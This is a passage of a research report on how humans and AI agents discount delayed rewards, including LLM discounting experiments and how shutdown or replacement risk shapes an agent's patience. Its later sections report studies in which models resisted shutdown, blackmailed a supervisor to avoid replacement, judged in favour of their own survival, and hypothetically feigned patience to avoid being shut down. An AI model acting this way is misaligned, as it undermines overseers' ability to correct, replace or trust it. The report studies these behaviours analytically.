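Delaying both dates by 26 weeks lowered the share by 45 percentage points when payment was certain, but by only 6 points when the chance of payment was 50 per cent.

Halevy's explanation is that people treat only the present as certain. Suppose someone sees a 1 per cent chance each week that a promised reward will fall through. To her, a promise of 110 florins in four weeks is a 96 per cent chance of getting them, and she may take 100 now because she gives extra weight to certainty. When the payments are due in 26 and 30 weeks, the chances are 77 and 74 per cent. Neither payment is certain, so she chooses the larger one. If the experimenter gives both payments in the earlier pair only a 50 per cent chance of being made, the immediate one is no longer certain either, and she has less reason to choose it.

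Halevy argued in 2008 that if someone regards only the present as certain, her impatience diminishes with delay exactly when her choices between gambles depart from expected utility. *Strotz meets Allais*, a later correction, shows that diminishing impatience doesn't imply giving extra weight to certainty. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2019), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, worked out the exact conditions that connect the two. A researcher who suspects that an agent gives extra weight to certainty should therefore test for this with gambles that involve no delay.

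Such a premium would also affect the factorial design, because removing the last 1 per cent of risk could change an agent's choices more than reducing it from 10 to 9 per cent. The line would then bend sharply near zero, and an intercept estimated only from higher risks would overstate the pure rate. The researcher therefore needs to include some very low stated risks as well as a guarantee.

In *Rational Snacking* (2013), Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin directly changed how much 28 children aged three to five trusted an adult's promises. The adult twice promised each child something better for waiting, first new art supplies and then better stickers. She brought half of the children what she had promised and returned to the other half with only an apology. She then gave each child a marshmallow and promised a second one if the child could wait without eating the first.

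Children who had met the reliable adult waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and those who had met the unreliable one waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds. Nine of the 14 in the reliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 in the unreliable group. Two broken promises are unlikely to have changed how much the children cared about later pleasures as such, so most of the difference probably came from what they expected the adult to do. The broken promises may also have upset them and made waiting harder. The study was small, and it doesn't show that the children had no pure time preference, since five of the children with good reason to trust the adult still didn't wait to the end.

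### Disbelief and strategic answers

Operators can build the same kind of trust with an artificial agent by making short guarantees and keeping them. Suppose H initially gives a 50 per cent chance that their guarantees are genuine, and expects its usual risk of 1/11 per step if they are not. H would have a 62 per cent chance of running to the end of a five-step guarantee even if the guarantee were worthless, so one kept guarantee raises its trust only to 62 per cent. Five raise it to about 92 per cent. If the operators then guarantee the next ten steps, H values a unit due at the end of them at 0.86, compared with 0.63 before it had seen any guarantee kept. P values the unit at 0.349 in both cases.

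With a world-directed agent, the researcher can measure belief in a guarantee more directly. The operators offer H a choice between a tree planted in ten steps' time if H is still running and a tree planted at the same time with some fixed probability. Because the dates are the same, β doesn't affect the choice. Without a guarantee, H is indifferent when the probability is 38.6 per cent. If H believes a new guarantee completely, it will be indifferent only at 100 per cent. This test doesn't work for an agent that cares only about what happens to itself, because the alternative is also worthless to it if it has been shut down.

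Agents may also answer strategically. Some experiments save time by adjusting each offer to the previous answer, raising the later reward whenever the participant chooses the sooner one. Cheung reports that some economists distrust this method because participants might misreport early on to get better offers. With its survival guaranteed, H should prefer anything above 1.11 units in ten steps to 1 unit now. If it pretends to be impatient, it can hold out until the offer reaches 2.87 units, and the researcher will mistake it for P. A list of choices fixed in advance removes this opportunity, especially if the researcher pays out one choice picked at random.

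The way the researcher rewards answers doesn't ensure that they are honest if the agent cares about what happens after the experiment. An agent that expects its operators to shut down impatient systems has a reason to appear patient. P could imitate H by answering as if it valued the later unit at 0.904 under a guarantee, 0.568 at half the usual risk and 0.349 at the full risk. It might do so even if each answer reduced its reward, if it thought its survival was at stake. H could also hide its patience if it expected only impatient agents to receive larger rewards.

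A researcher can expose this kind of pretence by comparing an agent's answers with its choices in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. P might claim to value a unit in ten steps at 0.904 but repeatedly pass up maintenance that takes half a unit now and saves a full unit ten steps later. The researcher would need to know both amounts independently, because otherwise a dislike of maintenance could explain the same behaviour.

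## How language models choose between sooner and later rewards

A researcher can describe two payments to a language model, ask it to choose one, and repeat the question thousands of times with different sums and delays. Early results suggested steep discounting. In 2023, Goli and Singh found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. Newer models look more patient on a standard questionnaire, but one model's estimated discount rate rose from well below the human rate to above it when researchers changed how they measured it.

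### The shape of the curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum of $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 at 12 months, the model gives a dollar in a year half the weight of a dollar today.

They then checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve fitted these weights better. The two curves diverge at long delays. If the weight is 50 per cent at 12 months, it falls to about 3 per cent at 60 months on an exponential curve, but only to about 17 per cent on a hyperbolic one. The weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Larger models tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse than smaller ones did. The main analysis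 left out models whose answers produced no consistent discount curve, so the trend may not hold for language models in general.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape of the discount curve doesn't establish this, because a hyperbolic discounter can be very impatient. A payment five years away keeps less than 2 per cent of its full weight under a hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per month, but 55 per cent under an exponential curve with a rate of 1 per cent a month. The hyperbolic curve gives more weight than the exponential one only to payments more than about 54 years away.

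The shape of the discounting doesn't reveal its source either. Sozou showed that an agent with no pure time preference can discount hyperbolically because it is unsure of its hazard rate. A pure time preference could also be hyperbolic. Or the models may be imitating the people whose writing they learned from, since people also tend to discount hyperbolically. Imitation would explain why the fit improves with model size, if larger models reproduce human patterns more accurately. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences over a wide range of outcomes were more alike, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

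### One model, two discount rates

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people using a questionnaire that Kris Kirby and colleagues gave to patients addicted to heroin and a control group in 1999. The questionnaire has 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Its scoring assumes that a reward's value falls with delay along the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt), with t in days, so a higher k means steeper discounting. Someone who is indifferent between $20 now and $55 in a week has a k of (55/20 − 1)/7 = 0.25 per day.

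The researchers gave the questionnaire to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small models that anyone can download. They told each model to answer either as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances or as a heroin user in treatment. They also report results for a Claude model from Anthropic and a Gemini model from Google. The last column below shows the present value of $100 due in 30 days for each k.

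| Respondent | k per day | Value now of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B as an ordinary adult | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B as an ordinary adult | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $89 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $72 |
| Human heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the models' discount rates were 3 to 8 times lower than those of the human controls. The 3-fold difference comes from comparing Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user, with people who did not use drugs. Without the heroin role, the models' rates were 5 to 8 times lower.

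The researchers also measured the later sum at which the Qwen models' answers switched. For each of the 27 questions, they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one. Qwen3-4B, again answering as an ordinary adult, switched on 26 questions. The median k at these switching points was 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire estimate and higher than the figure for the human controls.

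The two results can differ this much because each answer on the questionnaire only sets a limit on k. Choosing $55 in a week over $20 now shows that k is below 0.25 for that question, whereas a switching point gives a specific value. The questionnaire's score is the single k that is consistent with the most answers, and it can be far from the values given by most of the switching points. Those values also varied widely, with a mean of 0.076 and a maximum of 0.657, so no single discount rate describes how Qwen3-4B chose. People might also look less patient and less consistent if measured by switching points, but Kirby's participants took only the questionnaire.

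Qwen3-4B was less willing to wait when it was asked to reason briefly in writing before answering. With this prompt, the researchers found a switching point on only 10 of the 27 questions. The model once chose $31 now over $620 in a week. An agent that discounted only for the risk of not being paid would make that choice only if it put the risk above 95 per cent. When the later sum was $85, the model's reasoning mentioned inflation, which could hardly matter over seven days.

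The models' written reasons sometimes contradicted their choices. In the role of a heroin user, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. It also chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days, but switched to the later payment when it rose to $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for immediate payment both times. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 now, on the grounds that waiting might help with impulse control.

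Immediate needs and inflation would both be impure reasons for discounting, since they make a later sum less useful. But if a model gives the same argument for opposite choices, its explanations are not reliable evidence of why it chose as it did.

### Choosing under a deadline

Researchers can use a deadline to test whether a model can adjust to a limit on when benefits count. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in 10 years. Most prompts told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon, such as two years. The researchers also varied the order of the options, their labels and the description of the situation, for a total of 960 prompts per model.

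With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a model that follows the instruction should always choose it. The table shows the share of prompts on which each of four models chose the 10-year payment instead. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without a separate reasoning stage.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
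|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Only some of the leading commercial models, including Claude, GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly on at least 95 per cent of the prompts with deadlines of one to five years. Most of the downloadable models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer were right less than half the time. A longer deadline seems to have made Qwen3-4B more likely to choose the later payment, even when that payment would still arrive too late.

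Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed in a different way. Its 50 per cent at two years came from the order of the options rather than from indecision. It chose whichever payment came first in the prompt, so reversing the order reversed its choice every time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues believe that the Claude models passed by following a simple rule, choosing the sooner payment for any deadline under ten years, rather than by working out which payment would arrive in time. Their evidence is weak for Claude Opus 4.7. The later payment always came after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at ten years. The smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, but Opus 4.7 remained stable. Moving the later payment to year eight and setting a nine-year deadline would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that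 checks delivery dates should then choose the later payment, while one that follows the ten-year rule should choose the sooner one.

The prompts with no deadline come closer to measuring a default time preference. On these, Opus 4.7 chose the 10-year payment 94 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 88 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55 per cent. Sonnet's choices depended heavily on the order of the options. It chose the later payment on 94 per cent of prompts that listed the sooner one first, and on 17 per cent of those that listed the later one first.

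Order effects like this also complicate other experiments. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers. This stops the order from favouring either option, but it makes a model that always picks whichever option is listed first appear exactly indifferent.

Choices without a deadline also conflict with the questionnaire results. At Qwen3-4B's questionnaire k of 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 now and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so the model should take the $20,000, but it chose the $100,000 about 97 per cent of the time. The size of the sums may explain part of the difference. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, note that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and a model trained on human writing might do the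 same.

More reasoning may make a model's choices more consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on four basic conditions for expected-utility choice, including transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C). Models met the conditions more often when they used a built-in reasoning mode, and models without one often failed even basic requirements. Tak and colleagues therefore consider models without a reasoning mode unsuitable for economic experiments. That would rule out Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely.

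### Shifting the choice from outside and inside

If a model's discounting were a settled preference, telling the model to think about the future should not change its discounting much. Mazyaki and colleagues measure this change with the Manipulability of Time Orientation, the difference between the time preference a model reveals under prompts that stress the future and under prompts that stress the present. For example, if a model chose the later option 80 per cent of the time under the first kind of prompt and 30 per cent under the second, its rate of choosing the later option would differ by 50 percentage points.

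Mazyaki and colleagues adapted tests designed for people and compared several models with a human sample. Two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when prompts stressed the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. The researchers think it is useful for prompts to be able to shift an assistant's time preferences, since it should be able to plan for a cautious saver and for someone who needs money this week. This flexibility also makes it harder to measure a model's own discount rate, because the estimate depends partly on the instructions.

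Researchers can also change a model's choices without changing the prompt. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for a pattern in the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that separates short-term from long-term options. They used 300 pairs of options that did not explicitly mention time, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". A simple classifier used the activations at layer 26 of 36 to distinguish short-term from long-term options with 99.2 per cent accuracy on pairs it had not trained on.

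To steer the model, they averaged the activations for the long-term options and subtracted the average for the short-term ones. This gave them a direction, which they scaled to length 1. They then added a multiple α of it to the activations at one layer while the model was running:

h → h + αv

where h is the list of activations and v is the direction. A positive α should push the model towards long-term options and a negative α towards short-term ones.

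They tested this on 20 new prompts by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the text of the two options. Without steering, the long-term text was about 1.2 times as probable as the short-term text, averaged over the word fragments the model processes. Steering with α = 50 at layer 22 raised this ratio to about 4. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and less well at layer 26, where the classifier had been most accurate, so the layer where a concept is easiest to detect is not necessarily the best place to change it.

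Steering also changed longer answers. The researchers asked 13 open questions, such as what a team should focus on in a major organisational challenge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the answers from −10 (short-term thinking) to +10 (long-term thinking). Steering at layer 22 in one direction raised the average rating by 2.2 points and moved the answers towards resilience and redesign. Steering in the other direction lowered the average by 4.0 points and moved the answers towards urgency and immediate steps. The researchers did not check these ratings against human judgments. In trial runs at a steering strength of 60, the output became incoherent.

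These results are good evidence that something inside the model influences whether it favours short-term or long-term options, but much weaker evidence that it is a discount rate. Firefighting and culture-building differ in urgency and tone as well as in when their benefits arrive, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues accept that the direction may reflect such features. The steering tests also did not vary the delay systematically, so they cannot show whether steering changes k.

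Even if steering did change a model's discount rate, it might do so through either the pure factor β or the model's estimate of the risk. If the model has world-directed goals, a choice between two trees that would be planted on the same date, one only if the model is still running and the other with a fixed probability, could help to tell these apart. β doesn't affect this choice because the dates are the same.

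Another experiment provides tentative evidence that a deadline and a default preference work differently inside the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see which parts of the network changed the choice. When both prompts contained a deadline, strong effects came from both attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. When neither prompt contained a deadline, the effect came mainly from attention in layers 21 and 22.

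A deadline is an impure reason to prefer a sooner reward, so this method might eventually help separate impure discounting from a basic preference. However, the comparison without deadlines used only ten pairs of prompts, and the model's default preference might also rest partly on impure reasons.

### Whose discounting do the answers show?

A language model that chooses $20 now over $55 next week on a questionnaire receives no money and loses nothing by waiting. Its choice might reflect what it would advise a user to do or what it predicts a person would say, rather than its own preferences. Many experiments on people also use imaginary payments, but a person can imagine spending $55, while it is unclear what use a model would have for the money.

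Researchers could offer rewards that affect a task the model is already doing, so that its choice has consequences for a goal it is pursuing. For example, it could choose between ten minutes of computing time now and fifteen minutes an hour later, and researchers could check how much each option helps it finish the work. The delay would itself affect the task, so they would have to account for deadlines and for work that becomes easier once an early step is complete.

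The models may also be imitating people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to do this when giving them the Kirby questionnaire, and the models' answers changed with the role. The heroin role raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, compared with a factor of about 1.9 between the two human groups. Models can also imitate people without being told to, since they learn from human writing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite other research in which models reproduced human economic biases, including a 2026 paper for the Federal Reserve by Thomas Cook and colleagues.

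If a model predicts how a 35-year-old would choose, its answers reflect that person's reasons for discounting, such as doubts about payment or an expectation of higher earnings. Dividing the resulting discount factor by the model's own chance of survival would be meaningless. A guarantee that the model will keep running would also have no effect on the answers, because the imagined person was never at risk of being shut down. A researcher who relied on the guarantee alone could easily mistake this imitation for pure time preference.

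One could check this by separately varying the chance that the person in the role dies before the payment and the chance that operators shut the model down. If the answers change only with the first, the model is probably choosing on behalf of that person. Mazyaki and colleagues offer a simpler starting point because they also examined how models choose for themselves as AI decision makers. When choosing as AIs, the models that reasoned correctly about time orientation favoured the future. This may still be imitation, since training data also includes a great deal of text about how an AI system is supposed to behave.

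Even if the results reflect imitation, they can still be relevant to how a model will act. A habit learned from human text could guide an agent's decisions about its own work. It could also amount to a pure time preference, as could a habit left over from training with a discount factor. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered open questions, more than 60 per cent of their answers named the option that their forced choices had ranked highest. But these were verbal answers, and a model might behave differently when it has to carry out a plan.

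The choices without a deadline suggest that the models were not allowing for the chance that they would be withdrawn. Suppose a model has no pure time preference, wants the money only while it is running, and sees a 50 per cent chance of being withdrawn in any two-year period. It should give a payment in ten years less than 4 per cent of the weight it gives the same payment in six months, so $500,000 in ten years would be worth less to it than $20,000 in six months. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment every time it was $300,000 or $500,000.

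The simplest explanation for Opus 4.7's apparent patience is that it was answering for someone else, since some of the prompts put the model in the role of the head of a household. It may instead have expected to run for much longer, or it may have cared about how the money would be used after it stopped running. The patience is therefore poor evidence that the model expects to keep running.

Neither the $1,000 experiment nor the tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues specified a chance that the model would be shut down before the later payment. At best, their data show γ, but not how it divides between β and s. The deadline test comes closest, but its prompts specified which period to consider without saying that the models would stop running at the end of it. Separating β from s would require something like the factorial design.

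The existing results can help researchers decide which models to test and how. A model that ignores a two-year deadline, or whose choice depends on the order of the options, is unlikely to give useful answers about a 5 per cent chance of shutdown. Larger models and those with a reasoning mode look more promising. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models get larger, the value they give to a gamble comes closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities, and valued extra money nearly in proportion to the amount. Both properties would make a response to stated shutdown risk easier to interpret.

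The wording of the risk could still distort the results. When Tak and colleagues prompted models to show even mild fear, the models refused every gamble. An alarming description of shutdown might make a model choose the safer option whatever probability the researchers state. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. If researchers state the risk for the sooner reward but leave it vague for the later one, the model may choose the sooner reward because its odds are clear, and appear more impatient than it is.

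## Whether replacement counts as an end

An agent that expects its operators to stop it has a reason to hurry only if being stopped would end something it values. So far, this report has defined the survival probability s as the chance that the agent itself keeps running. That definition suits an agent that wants points credited to itself, but for an agent that wants trees in a park, who takes over its job may matter more than whether it keeps running.

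### Four kinds of ending

Operators can end an agent's work in at least four ways. They can shut the agent down without replacing it. They can replace it with a successor that has the same goals, such as a faster version of the same system, or with a successor that has different goals. They can also retrain it, so that the same system keeps running but pursues different goals.

What the agent loses depends on whether its goals are self-directed (about what happens to the agent) or world-directed (about how the world goes, whether or not the agent is running). Suppose an agent runs a tree nursery. It has no pure time preference (β = 1) and estimates a 10 per cent chance at every step that its operators will end its work. It can plant a small tree today or raise a larger one that somebody must plant ten steps from now. The table shows what one unit of value from the later tree is worth to the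 agent now.

| What the operators may do | Agent that wants points for trees it plants | Agent that wants trees in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Shut it down with no successor | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Replace it with a successor that has the same goals | 0.349 | 1 |
| Replace it with a successor that has different goals | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Retrain it to pursue something else | 0.349 | 0.349 |

The agent whose goal is to earn points loses them whenever it is replaced, because even a successor with the same kind of goal would plant the tree but collect the points for itself. The agent whose goal is to have trees planted loses nothing if its successor shares that goal and is equally good at the job. It has as much reason to avoid retraining as shutdown, although retraining would leave it running.

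Shutdown takes away a world-directed agent's influence over the future, but later outcomes still matter to it. The benefit from a tree that will grow without further help has a weight of 1 in all four cases, even if the operators shut the agent down at the next step. The agent discounts only benefits that depend on somebody continuing its work. If it expects a shutdown with no successor, it will prefer half a unit from a tree that needs no help to a full unit from one that somebody must plant in ten steps. An observer might think the agent is patient about one project and impatient about another.

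Successors will rarely share an agent's goals for certain. Let q be the chance that a replacement abandons the goal. If every successor faces the same risk of replacement, p, the goal loses its last pursuer with probability p × q at each step, so

γ = β × (1 − p × q)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, γ is 0.995 and the later tree is worth 0.951. A researcher who divided this γ by the agent's own survival probability of 0.9 would get a β of about 1.11, as if the agent cared more about later benefits than earlier ones.

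A successor with different goals may still do part of the job. If it would plant one in five of the trees it finds in the nursery, and later successors would do the same, the weight on a tree due in t steps is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^t

This discount weight is 0.92 after one step, 0.479 after ten and about 0.204 after fifty, and it never falls below 0.2. The curve looks similar to a hyperbolic one. Sozou's explanation of that shape depends on an uncertain hazard, but here the hazard is constant and the agent knows it exactly.

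Such an agent may also abandon its plans for a good reason. At the start, it prefers 1.05 trees at step 51 to 1 tree at step 50, because a successor will probably be in charge by then and waiting one more step will reduce the trees' value only slightly. If the agent is still running at step 50, it could itself be replaced at the next step, so it values the 1.05 trees at only 0.966 and takes the 1 tree.

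Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, gives a condition for an agent that values its own survival only as far as it serves its goal. Take two worlds, A and B, that differ only in whether the agent is running. If U is the value that the agent gives to a world and G is how far that world achieves its goal, the condition is

U(A) − U(B) = G(A) − G(B)

Suppose the park will get 100 trees if the agent keeps running and 99 if it stops. An agent that meets Mao's condition will sacrifice at most one tree to keep running. An agent that would sacrifice five also values running as an end in itself.

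An agent may accept replacement even when it has something to lose. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent can have several goals, and that survival may help with one and conflict with another. An agent that wants to grow trees, but also wants to respect its operators' decisions, may let them replace it with a worse gardener, so its compliance would not show that it expected to lose nothing.

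### What a language model takes itself to be

When an agent's goal is self-directed, whether replacement counts as an end depends largely on what counts as the agent. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run on thousands of machines at once. If a company stops one of those machines, a model that identifies with the process running on it has ended, but one that identifies with its weights has lost nothing.

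In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models to describe themselves in one of five ways: as their weights, a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The definitions behind the training also specified when each kind of self ends. For example, a model that is its goal ends once no system pursues that goal. Hao and Ho removed any training example that expressed a wish to survive or any other preference.

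They then asked the models to approve or reject proposals that would permanently end one part of their deployment. Each kind of model became more likely to reject proposals to end whatever it identified with. Compared with the original models, the rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Rejections fell in 14 of the 20 other combinations of model and deployment part, so the models did not become more likely to reject proposals in general.

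In another test, a maintainer proposed shutting the model down, deleting its weights and giving its work to a substitute that could do it equally well. The substitute was either an identical deployment or an unrelated system from another series. The table shows how often models approved the proposal.

| What the model took itself to be | Identical substitute | Unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
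| Original models, without this training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |

The models that identified with a goal come closest to the agent that wants trees. They nearly always accepted an identical substitute, and accepted an unrelated one about half the time. This could be consistent with identifying with the goal, because the scenario did not specify whether other systems would go on pursuing it. The original models did not treat an identical substitute as a smaller loss, and fewer than 1 per cent of their answers identified such a deployment as themselves.

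All these answers concerned imaginary proposals, and Hao and Ho had deliberately instilled the self-descriptions, but the results are still good evidence that a model's idea of itself can change which endings it resists, even when the chance of replacement stays the same. So a researcher who knew exactly how often a company replaces its models would still not know what survival probability to use for one of them.

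Hao and Ho also gave models control over a successor. Models that had learned to identify with something that can exist in several places tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves. An agent that controls its successor can lower q itself, so it can't treat the risk of losing its goal as fixed, just as an agent that can resist shutdown can't treat p as fixed.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

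Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, then told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

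A model might resist shutdown either to preserve itself or to finish the problems. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tried to find out which, using a version of the same test. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

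| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown before the task is finished | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown has priority | 100% |
| Clear priority, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

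The condition in which the task was already finished is the most informative about the models' goals, because a model would then lose something by being replaced only if it had a goal beyond the task, such as continuing to run. Full compliance in this condition therefore suggests that unfinished work caused most of the earlier resistance. However, a model with a mild preference for continuing to run might also have complied if following instructions was a higher priority.

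Thorstad presents the news of replacement as also removing the resistance. But in that condition the researchers kept the clear statement of priority, which had already removed the resistance. The result shows only that the news did not bring it back. Compliance was already at its maximum with clear instructions, so a small effect of replacement could easily have been missed. Adding the news to the condition with 84 per cent compliance would have been more informative, because the rate could have moved in either direction.

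Gemini may not have believed that anyone would shut it down. In 89 per cent of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, Gemini considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Google DeepMind concludes that this test is too sensitive to wording to provide much evidence about self-preservation.

In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that clear instructions might merely outweigh a model's reasons for staying on. The reader argued that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, and that a model that resists in order to finish its maths problems is already acting on that reason. One of the researchers replied that this reason is tied to one task and isn't evidence of a general wish to survive. Both agree that the models resisted in order to finish the task, but the experiment can't settle their disagreement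 about whether this is an early sign of broader resistance.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. It inserted stop requests into records of programming work and gave each model a way to check whether a request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks.

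Depending on the setting, between 12 and 26 per cent of the non-compliant responses gave the importance of the task as their reason, and between 5 and 14 per cent mentioned work that was nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason, at 39 per cent, was that the request looked suspicious. About half of the non-compliant responses on the software repairs gave no justification. Another model sorted the explanations into categories, which Biyani and colleagues caution do not establish a model's real motive.

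Models stopped most reliably when told that the team behind the task had cancelled it and would not use their changes. In the developer sessions, they failed to comply with 0.3 per cent of these requests, compared with 2.7 per cent of plain requests to stop. We would expect this from a world-directed agent, which has no reason to finish work that nobody will use. But models also failed to comply with only 0.4 per cent of emergency halts from a human overseer, so a clear source of authority may work just as well.

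Compliance also depends on whether a model believes the request is genuine. Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks was 23 per cent when it had no way to check who sent the request, and 0 per cent when it could check. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely refused genuine requests, obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none. How often a model stops may therefore simply reflect how readily it believes what it reads.

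### When another system will take over

Lynch and colleagues (2025), in a study for Anthropic, gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor after learning that he planned to shut it down. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later paper on harmful behaviour by agents, describes competing goals and replacement as two triggers in such experiments. Lynch and colleagues' conditions separate these triggers, so a model can face only a conflict with the company's goals or only a threat of replacement.

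A world-directed agent has a reason to resist replacement if its goals conflict with the company's, because the company may undo what the agent is trying to achieve. Without such a conflict, it has much less reason to resist, provided that its successor will pursue the same goal. A model that still resists may value its own survival, doubt that the successor will do the job as well, or be imitating stories in which machines fight back.

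Later training has changed the behaviour a great deal. *Teaching Claude why* reports blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4, but none in the same evaluation for any Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the behaviour largely to the models' initial training, which safety training had failed to correct. In one experiment, training on examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of harmful choices only from 22 to 15 per cent, but rewriting the examples to include ethical reasoning lowered it to 3 per cent.

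This training gave the models no new information about how soon Anthropic would replace them, so a model could stop blackmailing people without any change in its patience or its estimate of its survival. Neither a low blackmail rate nor a high one is evidence of how patient a model is.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looked for a preference for survival that models might not report. It showed 23 models the test scores of a deployed system and of a candidate to replace it, whose average score was up to 5 percentage points higher. Each model judged the same scores twice, once in the role of each system. A world-directed agent should recommend the same system both times, since it prefers whichever will do more good.

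In more than 40 per cent of the 1,000 scenarios, most of the models advised against the switch when answering as the deployed system and in favour of it when answering as the candidate. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7 per cent for a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. Random answers would produce this reversal and its opposite in a quarter of the scenarios each, but Migliarini and colleagues found that the opposite reversal was extremely rare.

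The reversals show that the assigned role affected the models' judgment, but a wish to survive is only one possible cause. A model that thought its job was to argue for whichever system it represented would give the same answers. Reasoning also reduced the effect, from a rate of 76.6 per cent for a version of Qwen3-30B without reasoning to 33.2 per cent for a version with it. The models may have acted as advocates when they answered quickly, though a model that thinks for longer might also be better at hiding a preference.

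Models reversed their advice less often when Migliarini and colleagues described the successor as a continuation of the model than when they described it as a competitor. The nursery example predicts this difference if a model takes "continuation" to mean that its goals will survive. The friendlier description may also have given the model less reason to act as an advocate. Telling the model the successor's goals, without calling the successor a continuation or a competitor, would help separate the two explanations.

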